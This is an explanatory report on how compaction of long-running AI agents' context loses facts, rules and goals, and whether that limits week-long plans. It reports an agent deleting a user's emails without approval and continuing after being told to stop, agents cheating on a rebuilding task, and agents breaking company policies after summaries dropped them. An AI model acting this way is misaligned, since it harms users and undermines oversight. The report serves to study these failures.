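# How the stored state of long-running AI agents degrades, and whether this limits long-run plans

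## How an agent keeps track of its work beyond the context window

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions as well as writing answers. A program called the harness gives the model its task, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model requests (running a command, opening a web page, editing a file) and returns the results until the work ends. A long run produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the agent has to continue from shortened records of what it has done. Those records leave things out and pick up mistakes. Whether this limits what an agent can complete over several weeks depends first on how the records are made.

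### Tokens, tool calls and the agent loop

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model takes in one sequence of tokens and produces another. It carries nothing over from one call to the next, so its input must contain all the information it needs about the task. Its context window is the largest input it can take. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists a window of 1 million tokens for that model, and the forum post *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* gives 1,050,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

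The model acts through tool calls. The harness sends it a system prompt of standing instructions and a list of tools with their names and parameters. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request instead of ordinary text. The harness executes the request, adds the result to the history and sends the whole history back for the next call. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) describes this process as two nested loops, using OpenAI's open-source coding agent Codex as its reference. The outer loop waits for a message from the user. The inner loop calls the model and runs its tools until the model answers without requesting another tool, which can take dozens of rounds for a single message.

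In one worked example, a user asks Codex to fix a type error in main.py. The model reads the file, finds the fault on line 42, sends a patch and runs the tests. Each step adds to the history, and the test output is so long that the harness must shorten the history before the model can continue. If the shortened version keeps the decision about the fix but drops the details of the failing tests, the model may never repair the bug. If the decision is dropped instead, the model may work out the same fix again.

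### The three places of agent state

An agent's state is everything it relies on to continue its work. Part of this state is the text in the context window, which is the only part the model uses directly.

An agent can also have a memory store, which is text outside the context window that it can write to and read from in later sessions. Each item in the store, such as a fact, a rule or a lesson, is called an entry. The store can be as simple as a folder of files. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) evaluation software, the harness can warn the model when the window is nearly full. The model can then save key decisions, file paths and next steps before the older text disappears (UK AISI, *Compaction*). A harness can also add entries automatically. OpenAI's *Memories* page describes settings under which Codex generates memories from past threads and inserts them into future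 sessions.

The rest is environment state, the results of the work that exist outside the agent's notes, such as edited files, sent messages and database records. A patched main.py stays patched even if a summary omits the change, and an agent that has lost track can often open the file and look. The file shows what the agent changed, but seldom why, or which other fixes the agent had tried and ruled out.

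Harnesses commonly also keep a raw log, the unedited record of what the agent saw and did. The model usually does not receive the older parts of this log again, so they help the agent only if the harness lets it search them.

### One compaction, step by step

Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's history with a shorter text, usually a model-written summary. It starts when the history crosses a threshold, which developers set below the window's limit, partly because the history still has to fit into the call that summarizes it. Inspect's default threshold is 90% of the window. *Building an internal agent*, a practitioner's account of a company's in-house agent, gives 80%. The default in Anthropic's *Compaction* documentation is a fixed 150,000 tokens, which developers can lower to 50,000.

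The harness, or the model provider's server, then sends the history to a model with an instruction to summarize it. By default, Anthropic tells the model that the summary will replace the history and asks for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." UK AISI's default instruction is somewhat more specific and covers the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and context worth preserving. Developers can write their own instruction instead, for instance to preserve code snippets and variable names. OpenAI's *Compaction* page says that the company's service returns the compacted state in an encrypted form that people are not meant to read, so developers cannot easily check the result.

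The harness then replaces the older messages in the model's input with the summary, and the model continues from there. Harnesses differ in which messages they leave unsummarized. Inspect's summarizing method keeps the system prompt and the original input messages word for word, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes an option to keep the latest turns intact. An instruction that arrives halfway through a long run may not be covered by either exemption, in which case it stays in the model's input only if the summary includes it.

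From here on, the history begins with a summary. New tool results are added after it until the history reaches the threshold again, and the second summarizing call works on the first summary plus whatever has happened since. A detail from the opening hours can reach the second summary only if the first one kept it. Tirmazi and colleagues found this arrangement in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor, which are among the most widely used coding agents. They point out that each further compaction can only discard more, so if one compaction cannot preserve an answer, repeated compactions cannot either. This limit applies only to the chain of summaries, since an agent can still recover a lost detail by rereading a file or finding the right entry in its memory store.

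Whoever writes the summary must choose what to keep before knowing what later work will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats compaction as a prediction about relevance, and notes that a wrong prediction triggers no error message, so the agent carries on consistently with the faulty summary. Some harnesses delay summarizing by first removing text according to a rule. Claude Code shortens bulky tool outputs before it resorts to a summary, and OpenCode can delete old outputs. These rules can also remove something needed later, such as an old test result.

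### Context rot as a reason to compact early

Developers often compact an agent's context long before the window is full. Chen and colleagues cite advice from Anthropic to compact at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. Developers do this partly because a longer input costs more and takes longer to process at every call. They also do it to limit context rot, the fall in a model's accuracy as its input grows longer, even when all the needed information is present.

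The term "context rot" became common with Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). The paper tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as finding one sentence in a long document, and lengthened the input while keeping the task fixed. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and adding even one sentence that resembled the right answer lowered it further.

Agents show a related problem during real searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four large open models, with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens, on difficult research questions. Well before the window was full, many runs ended with the model giving up or offering a wrong answer that it had itself marked as uncertain. For the model GLM-4.7, 58.2% of runs on a web-search test called BrowseComp ended in one of these two ways, and prompting it to keep searching lowered the figure only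 to 57.8%. Compacting the history into a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens cleared away the traces of failed attempts, so the search went on. This lowered the figure to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%, but the agent made more than twice as many tool calls, and 41.6% of runs ended with no answer, compared with none before.

The length of a text may harm recall less than conflicting information within it. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) asked small open models to recall a code number hidden in a longer text. One of them, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler around the number. When the filler consisted of statements in the same format, some of which gave a rival value for the same code, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Rival values also lowered accuracy in short texts. Across five models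 and inputs of at most 2,048 tokens, accuracy was at least 97% without a rival and 25% to 52% with one or more. The models have at most 3 billion parameters and the task is artificial, but an agent's history is full of similar material, such as three versions of one file or a test result that a later run has overturned.

Recent large models handle long contexts much better. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) padded a set of reasoning puzzles with other, unsolved puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to about 790,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 44.2% to 42.0%, a difference within the noise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 96.3% on a test of telling apart similar items in conversations of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, where the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. For the newest models, context rot is a weaker reason to compact early than it was in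 2025, at least when the task is to find something in a fixed text. None of these tests goes much beyond a million tokens, and a week of agent work can take several times that many.

### Why harnesses carry the summary forward

If the raw log is still in storage, a harness could in principle use it to write a fresh summary whenever the model needs one, so errors would not pass from one summary to the next. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate the cost for a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary, at Claude Fable 5 prices. Reading the history costs $8 at $10 per million tokens, and writing the summary costs $5 at $50 per million, for a total of $13 per summary. The writing alone takes about 26 minutes at about 65 tokens a second. Reusing stored input (prompt caching) can reduce the $8 but not the $5 or the writing time, and the total cost rises as the log grows.

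The calculation assumes a fresh summary for every query, which is the most expensive approach. A harness could return to the log only when a compaction is due, which would be much cheaper but still slow. Even ordinary compaction accounted for 26% to 44% of the total running time in Chen and colleagues' tests with two smaller open models.

Some harnesses now save earlier context windows so that the agent can recover details missing from its notes or summary, provided that it looks for them. OpenAI introduced a feature of this kind with GPT-6 Astra. Codex keeps notes from one context window to the next, without repeatedly compressing them into a single summary, and can search the earlier windows for requirements or test results that the notes lack. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The in-house agent in *Building an internal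 agent* has a simpler version, which saves the old window as a file that the agent can open.

### An illustration: 45 compactions in a week

Suppose an agent works around the clock and adds 40,000 tokens an hour to its history. When its context reaches 160,000 tokens, its harness compacts it and restarts the agent from a 10,000-token summary. That leaves room for 150,000 new tokens, so the agent goes 3.75 hours between compactions. The table also gives figures for the same agent with a threshold of 900,000 tokens, close to the limit of the largest windows mentioned above.

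| Length of run | Tokens added | Compactions at 160,000 | Compactions at 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | about 1 million | about 6 | about 1 |
| One week | 6.7 million | about 45 | 7 or 8 |
| Four weeks | 27 million | about 180 | about 30 |

If an agent keeps an instruction from the first hour only in its context, the instruction has to survive about 45 rewrites to last the week and about 180 to last the month. A larger window cuts the number of rewrites by a factor of six, but the instruction can still be lost, and each compaction has to fit far more history into the same 10,000 tokens.

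By the same figures, a week's 45 ordinary compactions cost about $95 at Fable 5's prices. Summarizing the entire raw log each time instead would cost roughly $1,600, which some users might well pay. But after about 25 hours the log no longer fits into a window of a million tokens. The harness would then have to summarize it in pieces and combine the results, which again means summarizing summaries.

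Some accounts of AI risk depend on agents pursuing one aim for weeks or longer. Such an agent needs a coherent plan, in which later steps build on earlier ones and still serve the original goal. Degraded state might prevent this if the goal drops out of a summary or the notes gradually stop matching the facts. Developers' own statements differ. Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate", while Anthropic describes Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens and improving its work with its own notes. The question is whether the losses over 45 or 180 compactions are large enough to break such a plan, or whether the agent can use notes, files and searchable logs to repair them as it goes.

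## What one summary loses

The damage from 45 or 180 compactions starts with the damage from a single summary. A summary can omit something the later work needs, or distort the history by stating something it does not support. Mathematics can show how short a summary can be before omissions become unavoidable, but experiments have to measure how much those omissions hurt an agent. The results depend heavily on whether the agent can find the missing information elsewhere.

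### Why a shorter text must lose something

Suppose a database test fails because of a timeout in one coding session and because of a wrong password in another, and the sessions are otherwise identical. If both are summarized as "one database test still fails", an agent that has only the summary cannot tell which fault to fix. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that when two different histories produce the same summary, no model can recover the difference from that summary. Such pairs must exist because there are far more long texts than short ones. A longer summary makes them rarer but cannot eliminate them. Some information must therefore be lost, but the loss may do no harm, since the agent may never need the missing detail or may simply run the test again.

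Tirmazi and colleagues also ask how long a summary must be to answer a given kind of question. In their model, a condenser turns the history into a message with a fixed maximum length, and an interpreter later uses the message to answer a query. The query arrives only after the message is final. In most harnesses, the condenser is the summarizing call and the interpreter is any later call to the model.

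This matches a standard problem in computer science called one-way communication. Alice holds some data and Bob holds a question about it. Alice, who does not know the question, sends Bob a single message, and Bob must answer from that message alone. The one-way communication complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error rate below a chosen level. The two problems are equivalent because Alice can do what the condenser does and Bob what the interpreter does, and vice versa, so every compaction method corresponds to a communication method with the same message length and errors. The minimum length of a summary for a set of questions therefore equals the one-way communication complexity, and existing results about that complexity also apply to summaries.

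The equivalence covers cases where histories and questions come from a known distribution and the average error counts, and cases where an adversary picks the hardest history and question without seeing the summary. It does not cover an adversary who reads the summary first and then asks about whatever is missing. It also does not account for a model's ability to process information. No model can get below a minimum length given by the theory, but a language model may be unable to write or decode a short message that the theory shows would be enough.

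Summarizing a history can, in principle, take much less space than deleting parts of it by rule. Suppose an agent must later state exactly which items it came across from a catalogue of 1,024, each of which needs 10 bits to write down. A method that writes new text can record this in 1,024 bits, using one yes-or-no bit per catalogue item. A method that can only keep or drop the original items needs up to 10,240 bits, because it has to keep every item if they all occurred.

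### A list of 15,000 items

The clearest worked example is set membership, where every question has the form "Was this item on the list?" The Bloom filter, introduced in 1970, handles such questions well. It is a row of bits that all start at zero. To add an item, a program applies several fixed formulas to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to one. To check an item later, the program computes the same positions again. If any of those bits is zero, the item was never on the list. If all of them are one, the item was probably on the list, but other items may have set the same bits, so the filter occasionally gives a false positive.

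A Bloom filter needs about 1.44 × N × log₂(1/ε) bits for N items and a false positive rate of ε. For 15,000 items and a rate of 1%, that is 1.44 × 15,000 × 6.64, or about 144,000 bits (18 kilobytes). Any method that never misses a listed item needs at least about 100,000 bits at this error rate. The filter's size does not depend on the length of the items, so the saving can be large. The 15,000 web addresses that Tirmazi and colleagues used as a test list take up 7.28 million bits, about 50 times as much as the filter.

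The researchers gave a list of addresses, drawn from a larger collection, to Anthropic's compaction service, running Claude Opus 4.8. They told the model that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list, and let it choose how to represent the information. They then asked 200 questions, half about addresses on the list and half about others from the same collection. In three runs with different lists, the model answered 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% of the questions incorrectly, no better than chance. When the whole list stayed in the context window, the same model was wrong only 2% of the time, so nearly all the errors came from information lost during compaction rather than from difficulty with the questions.

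The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, a tenth of what a Bloom filter needs for a 1% false-positive rate. A filter of that size would still have got only about a third of the questions wrong. The model instead described the kinds of entries on the list (fake PayPal pages, hockey sites, addresses of malicious programs) and wrote that it could not store the entries themselves. The test covers one service and one kind of question, and the model had no tools. An agent with file access could have saved the list and searched it.

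### How closely agents' needs resemble this

Arbitrary web addresses are close to a worst case. Much of an agent's history is repetitive, and the task partly indicates which parts will matter. But long jobs do produce lists, such as files already checked, customers already contacted, and explanations already ruled out. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of an agent that records which outside software packages a project uses. The user later asks whether the project uses any package on a list of those with known security flaws. Since that list could name any package, a summary that always gives the right answer must be about as large as the record itself. A Bloom filter does not solve the problem. If it gives a false positive for 1% of absent packages and the user's list has 500 entries, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99%. In practice, the agent can usually open a file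 in the project that names its packages.

Agents also often need exact values, which a summary can lose. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 made-up measurements of drug activity to about a thirty-seventh of their length and then asked for 20 of the values. Claude gave 40% correctly and reported the other 60% as no longer available. In a second test with four models, Claude Opus gave 80% of the values after compression to half the original length, 45% after compression to a fifth and 15% after compression to a tenth. GPT-5.4 gave none even at half the length, which leaves room to copy half the text word for word. Presumably it wrote general statements instead of copying figures.

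These numbers are rough. The first test used only 20 questions, and its results are hard to reconcile with those of the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 40% of the values under severe compression in the first test, but none when the text was cut to a fifth of its length in the second. The researchers also propose a rival system that stores facts in a database, which has an advantage on text that consists only of figures. The tests still show that a summary is a bad place to keep a value that has to be exact. A summary that gives the value's location in a file would work much better.

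### Two hundred tasks interrupted once

A long plan depends on whether an agent can still finish its work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *CompAct-Bench*. They took 79 difficult web-search questions from BrowseComp, 96 software repairs from SWE-bench, and 25 office tasks from an internal test set. An agent, which they call the executor, attempted each task three times, and they kept only the tasks it solved every time. For each of these, they chose a successful run and cut it off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions.

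Twelve recent models then served as compactors. Each had to summarize the history up to the cut in 10% of its length in characters. The compactors revised their summaries until they were close to this target, so none gained an advantage by writing more. The executor then continued from the summary, with the full original instructions and the files restored to their state at the cut. Claude Opus 4.8 was the executor for all search and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex was the executor for all office work. The executor could take at most as many further actions as the successful run had needed from that point.

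On average, the executor completed 56.7% of the tasks after compaction. It completed 68.5% with the best compactor, Claude Opus 5, and 46.0% with the weakest, Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro. The type of work mattered more than the choice of compactor. Averaged over the twelve compactors, the success rate was about 74% in coding, 43% in search and 32% in office work.

Within each type of task, the length of the history had almost no correlation with success. In one search, the compactors received 145 rounds of results, about 700,000 characters. Only a small part of this mattered, and the executor succeeded with eleven of the twelve summaries. Another search had only seven rounds before the cut, and the executor failed with all twelve summaries.

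### Why search became harder and coding easier

The stage at which compaction happened had opposite effects in search and coding. To find out why, Chen and colleagues also let the executor continue without a summary. In coding they did this twice, once with the files as they were at the cut and once with the original files. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| What the executor received | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
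|---|---|---|---|
| Search: no summary | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Coding: original files, no summary | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Coding: files at the cut, no summary | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Coding: files at the cut and summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

A web search leaves nothing behind in the environment, so everything the agent has found out, including which candidates it has ruled out, exists only in its history. Without a summary, the executor has to start again, and a later cut leaves it fewer actions to do so. Summaries added 26 to 27 percentage points at every stage, so they did not become less useful as the search went on. But after a later cut, the summary had more findings to preserve and the executor had less chance to replace any that were missing.

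In coding tasks, the files hold much of the agent's progress. At the latest cut, restoring the files without a summary raised success from 15.6% to 71.9%, and adding the summary raised it another 14 points. By then the agent had edited a file in 88% of the tasks, compared with 30% at the earliest cut, and many continuations needed only one or two more actions. At the earliest cut, the summary made no clear difference.

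Coding loses this advantage when the agent has learned something but not yet used it. In one repair to a mathematics library, the agent had found the cause of a bug and the existing function that would fix it, but had not edited anything. Four summaries described the bug correctly but left out the function. Each time, the executor spent about half of its eight remaining actions finding the function again and ran out of actions before completing the repair. Eight summaries named the function, and the repair succeeded with four of them.

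### Omission and distortion in the summaries

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify what the compactors had got wrong. For each task, the model listed what the executor would need to know at the cut, 28 items on average. It then checked each summary against the list without seeing how the continuation had ended. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%.

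The annotator also labelled six kinds of error that made the summary a worse basis for further work. Some failed continuations stopped early, usually with a wrong answer, and the others used up all their actions. The table gives the share of each group whose summary contained each error. The last column compares failed runs with and without the error, and shows which behaviour was more frequent with it and by how many percentage points.

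| Error in the summary | Stopped early | Ran out of actions | Behaviour more frequent with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An important fact is missing | 47.8% | 48.8% | Repeating finished work (+18.2) |
| A statement contradicts the history | 40.3% | 35.2% | Repeating finished work (+7.4), acting on unchecked assumptions (+7.3) |
| A guess appears as a settled conclusion | 56.7% | 46.0% | Acting on unchecked assumptions (+5.2) |
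| A settled question is missing or open again | 0.0% | 3.6% | Repeating finished work (+14.2) |
| The state of the work is wrong or missing | 55.2% | 44.6% | Repeating finished work (+13.8) |
| A goal or restriction has changed or disappeared | 25.4% | 24.3% | Acting on unchecked assumptions (+10.5) |

Omissions mostly slowed the executor down, while distortions more often misled it. In one search task, the agent had to find the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked. The name, *Seeker 1*, had appeared in the search results, but on spam pages that the agent had rightly distrusted. Nine of the twelve compactors dropped the name, and the other three kept it only as part of the spam. The executor never searched for it and used its three remaining actions on general queries.

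In another search, the agent had to identify a school that had a Latin name and had replaced a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which fits several clues, although "Emmanuel" is Hebrew. Some summaries presented this college as the answer. Given two of these summaries, the executor submitted the wrong school after only two actions. The two summaries that led to the right answer had left other possibilities open.

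A third case shows that a summary can preserve a fact and still mislead. The agent was looking for a medical article with seven authors and had rejected a promising one because it had eight. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors, so a test that counts surviving facts would have scored them equally. Three recorded that the agent had rejected the article and one noted only the mismatch, and the executor succeeded with all four. The other eight described the article as still possible. With five of those, the executor used all 39 remaining actions without reaching the answer, often rechecking the article or related trials.

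The percentages in the table describe associations among failed runs only. Successful runs may have started from summaries with similar errors, so the figures do not show how often an error causes failure. The annotator was a language model. The researchers checked a sample of its labels by hand but do not report how often they agreed with them.

### How much of the drop compaction explains

Compaction probably did not cause the whole fall from 100% to 56.7%, even though the executor had solved every task three times out of three. The limit on further actions came from a single successful run, and another attempt at the same task may need more steps even with a perfect memory. In each type of task, more than 91% of the failed continuations had used all their actions. When the executor restarted coding tasks from the original files with about three quarters of the actions of the successful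 run, it completed only 48.5%, so the limit was clearly tight.

CompAct-Bench does not include a fair comparison, in which the executor would continue from the same point with its full history and the same limit on actions. The three screening attempts did not have this limit, and the other comparison removes the history. The 43-point drop is therefore best read as an upper estimate of the loss from compaction in these tasks. However, a shortage of actions does not explain every failure. In one search, the executor had 140 actions left but still submitted a wrong answer early with eleven of the twelve summaries.

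Small differences between compactors mean little, because the 95% confidence intervals of models with neighbouring scores overlap, although those of the best and weakest models do not. The paper describes each score as an average over three continuations, but eleven of the twelve overall scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 200. That would rarely happen with averages over three continuations, so some scores may be based on fewer.

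The tasks were also much shorter than weeks of work. The complete histories averaged 8,800 tokens in coding, 35,300 in search and 122,800 in office work, which all fit in current context windows without compaction. An agent that adds 40,000 tokens an hour, as in the illustration of a week's work above, would produce as much as the average office task in about three hours. Each task included only one compaction, and the summaries were very short. At the earliest cut in coding, the compactor had about 230 tokens to describe the state of the work. The agent in the illustration compresses its history even more, to about 6%, but its 10,000-token summary can hold far more detail.

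### Longer tasks with files on disk

Compaction seems to do much less damage when agents have more time and keep their work in files. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks with limits of six to ten hours. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code, or train a small language model. All runs used the OpenCode harness, with the compaction threshold varied between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The OpenAI models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, and the models in the main comparison had two or fewer at the highest.

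The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to the quality of results from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing papers when compaction was frequent. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more, where it matched the other two. Its score for rebuilding programs, where nearly all progress is in the files, did not depend on the threshold.

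Some models' scores depended on which model wrote the summaries. When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote them, GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before. Saving the complete history to a file before each compaction did not help: the two models with larger context windows scored about the same, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower, at about 0.24. The agents either needed little of the old history or used it poorly.

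Salle and colleagues conclude that compaction does little harm in such tasks because the goal stays fixed and the agent can reread its own files. They used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their scores also measure the finished product, so they would not show whether an agent had lost a rule about how to work, and such a rule may not be in any file.

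Chai and colleagues provide another estimate, from coding. Their system stores the model's internal record of earlier text (the values it computed when first processing that text) and brings back the parts that seem relevant to the current step. On long software tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded 48.4% of the time with this system and 43.8% with compaction alone. The gain of only about five points suggests that most of what the summaries left out was unnecessary or available elsewhere, although the system may also have failed to bring back some of what was needed.

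These results are compatible with the large drop in CompAct-Bench, where the executor had few actions to spare and, in search, no files to consult. When an agent has hours available and its work is saved on disk, it can repeat a search or reread a file, so an omission delays the agent instead of making it fail the task. An agent that works for weeks would usually have both the time and the files, but the files would not contain findings and reasons that it never wrote down.

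### Different summaries of the same history

Chance also partly determines what a summary omits. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same history can produce a different summary each time. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize identical histories ten times each. They compared the lengths of the ten summaries and used a separate model to score how similar their content was, with 1 meaning the same content.

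The standard deviation of summary length was 20% to 34% of the average for histories of 4,000 tokens, depending on the model, and 43% to 172% for histories of 96,000 tokens. Content similarity fell from a range of 0.65 to 0.83 to a range of 0.47 to 0.62. Consistency did not fall at every step, but for all four models the longest histories gave the least consistent content. These similarity scores measure the general content of a text and do not show which individual facts survived.

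The average summary also grew only about threefold, to roughly 3,000 tokens, as the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. Cim and colleagues suggest this is because models learned a typical summary length from their training examples. They found that asking for more detail had little effect, but their figures for one model, gpt-oss-120B, show a larger effect. With an input of 96,000 tokens, its summaries were about 1% as long as the history when the instruction asked for a concise text and about 4% as long when it asked for a very detailed one.

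The models in this experiment were Llama 3 and gpt-oss, which are well behind the best models of late 2026, but newer models also tend to write shorter summaries than requested. In a side test, Chen and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol for summaries of various lengths. For the office tasks, with histories of about 272,000 characters, the typical summary was 12% to 14% of the original length whether the target was 20% or 80%. A larger budget therefore does not guarantee a fuller summary, and part of the loss in practice occurs because models write short summaries even when they have room for more.

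Because of this variation, a successful test of a long-running agent is weaker evidence that the real run will succeed. Two copies of an agent with the same history can continue from different summaries of it, so a detail that survived compaction in the test may be missing in the real run. Longer histories produced less consistent summaries, so letting the history grow longer before compacting it means fewer summaries but possibly less predictable ones. Nobody has repeated the experiment with current models on histories close to a million tokens, the size at which a week-long agent with a large context window would compact.

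## What summaries do to rules, goals and plans

The losses described so far mostly concern facts, which an agent can often look up again. A summary also has to carry standing rules about how to work, the goal of the work, and the agent's intentions, such as its next steps. Rules disappear most easily, because an agent can keep working without them. Goals usually survive, though sometimes with a changed meaning. When a summary includes intentions, the agent may later treat its guess about what to do next as an established fact.

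In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent running on the open-source assistant OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails anyway. In a post that the developer Simon Willison quotes, Yue wrote that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on her account. Losing the instruction can explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it continued after she had repeatedly told it to stop.

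*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the case in 100 sessions with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. When the researchers then prompted it to continue, without approving any deletion, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary omitted the restriction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 whose summary included the restriction (8%).

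### Why rules drop out

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as an instruction that limits how an agent may work without being part of the goal. For example, removing the ban on deleting emails doesn't change the task of tidying the inbox. A summarizer that has to keep the task moving may therefore leave out the ban, especially if it is old and irrelevant to the current step. Salle and colleagues write that the agent can continue without the rule but needs it to work correctly.

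Developers often ask for rules to be kept in summaries. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems. Of these, 18 request the user's goals or constraints, 18 request the decisions made, and 17 request the remaining work. The prompt in Salle and colleagues' experiments explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still left many out.

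In the program-rebuilding task from those experiments, the agents were told not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write an original implementation. These three rules appeared only in the first message, which the summary replaced. On average, the first summary lacked about one of the rules and the tenth lacked about two. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.7 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5. Part of the increase over time is probably because the GPT models compacted far more often than Opus and so wrote most of the late summaries.

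Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, which contained 269 instructions still in force at a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent can tell from a half-built feature what the user wanted, but it can't tell from looking at a file that it must not touch it.

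Agents sometimes break rules that no summary has removed. In the program-rebuilding task, the agents that cheated started doing so before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

### From a lost rule to a broken one

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule makes an agent break it. Each session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. After some routine work and a compaction, the agent received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program then checked the agent's simulated tool call for the forbidden action.

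The experiment tested seven models on nine rules, with three runs per rule under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 runs in total and 189 per condition. The models never broke a rule when they had the full history, but they broke one in 30% of runs after a single compaction. Without ever receiving the rule, they broke it in 47% of runs, so compaction removed roughly two thirds of the rule's effect. Results varied widely between models. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 broke one in 59% of runs.

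In runs with five of the models, a language model judged whether the rule had survived in the summary. The agent broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it had survived and in 38% of the 315 runs where it had not. Some of these runs contained extra text meant to push the rule out. Three other judges checked 81 runs, and their judgments gave similar violation rates of 0% and 40%. Chen also tested the cause directly with GLM-5.1. The agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen restored it to the same summary.

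Chen then had three models continue from one another's summaries. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke a company rule, with 15 runs per combination.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM seemed immune in the main test because it was using its own summaries. When it used DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in 53% of runs. Chen concludes that violations depend on which model writes the summaries rather than which model is the agent. That is somewhat too strong, since Claude broke the rule only about a third as often as DeepSeek did when both used DeepSeek's summaries. Still, a developer who has a different model write the summaries cannot assume that the agent will follow rules as reliably as before.

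### Shorter summaries and longer histories

A tighter length limit makes a summary more likely to drop a rule. When Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that preserved the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Fifteen words is an extreme limit, though, and the 10,000-token summaries in the earlier illustration of a week's work have ample room for a few rules.

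But a summary can omit a rule even when it has room for it. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into histories of different lengths and found that summaries of longer histories lost more of the rules, although the summaries were all about the same length. In tool-using histories of 10,000 tokens, up to about 90% of the rules survived. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two prompts. The average across all compaction methods and types of history was 17%.

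That average probably understates how well current agents keep instructions. It includes simple methods that cut text by a fixed rule, and most of the language models were small or fairly old. Many of the histories were made by joining separate conversations, so an instruction from the first one could reasonably look out of date by the end. However, no method kept more than 28.6% of the naturally occurring instructions in real coding histories. The 81% in Salle and colleagues' sessions is far higher, perhaps because those users had stronger models.

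Most of these figures describe a single compaction. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds. The week-long agent in the illustration would go through about 45 compactions.

### Trained norms and written rules

Five of Chen's nine rules were arbitrary company policies, such as writing all emails in English or spending no more than $100. Compaction raised the violation rate for these rules by 50 percentage points. The other four rules prohibited actions that models often refuse anyway because of their training, such as disclosing a customer's social security number or turning off audit logs. The violation rate for these rose by only 6 points.

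The difference comes from where each norm is stored. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Compaction does not change these weights, so it cannot remove what the model learned in training. A company policy exists only as text, so it disappears from the agent's context if a summary omits it. The 6-point figure therefore does not show that summaries preserve safety rules better, because a model trained to refuse can do so even when the summary omits the rule.

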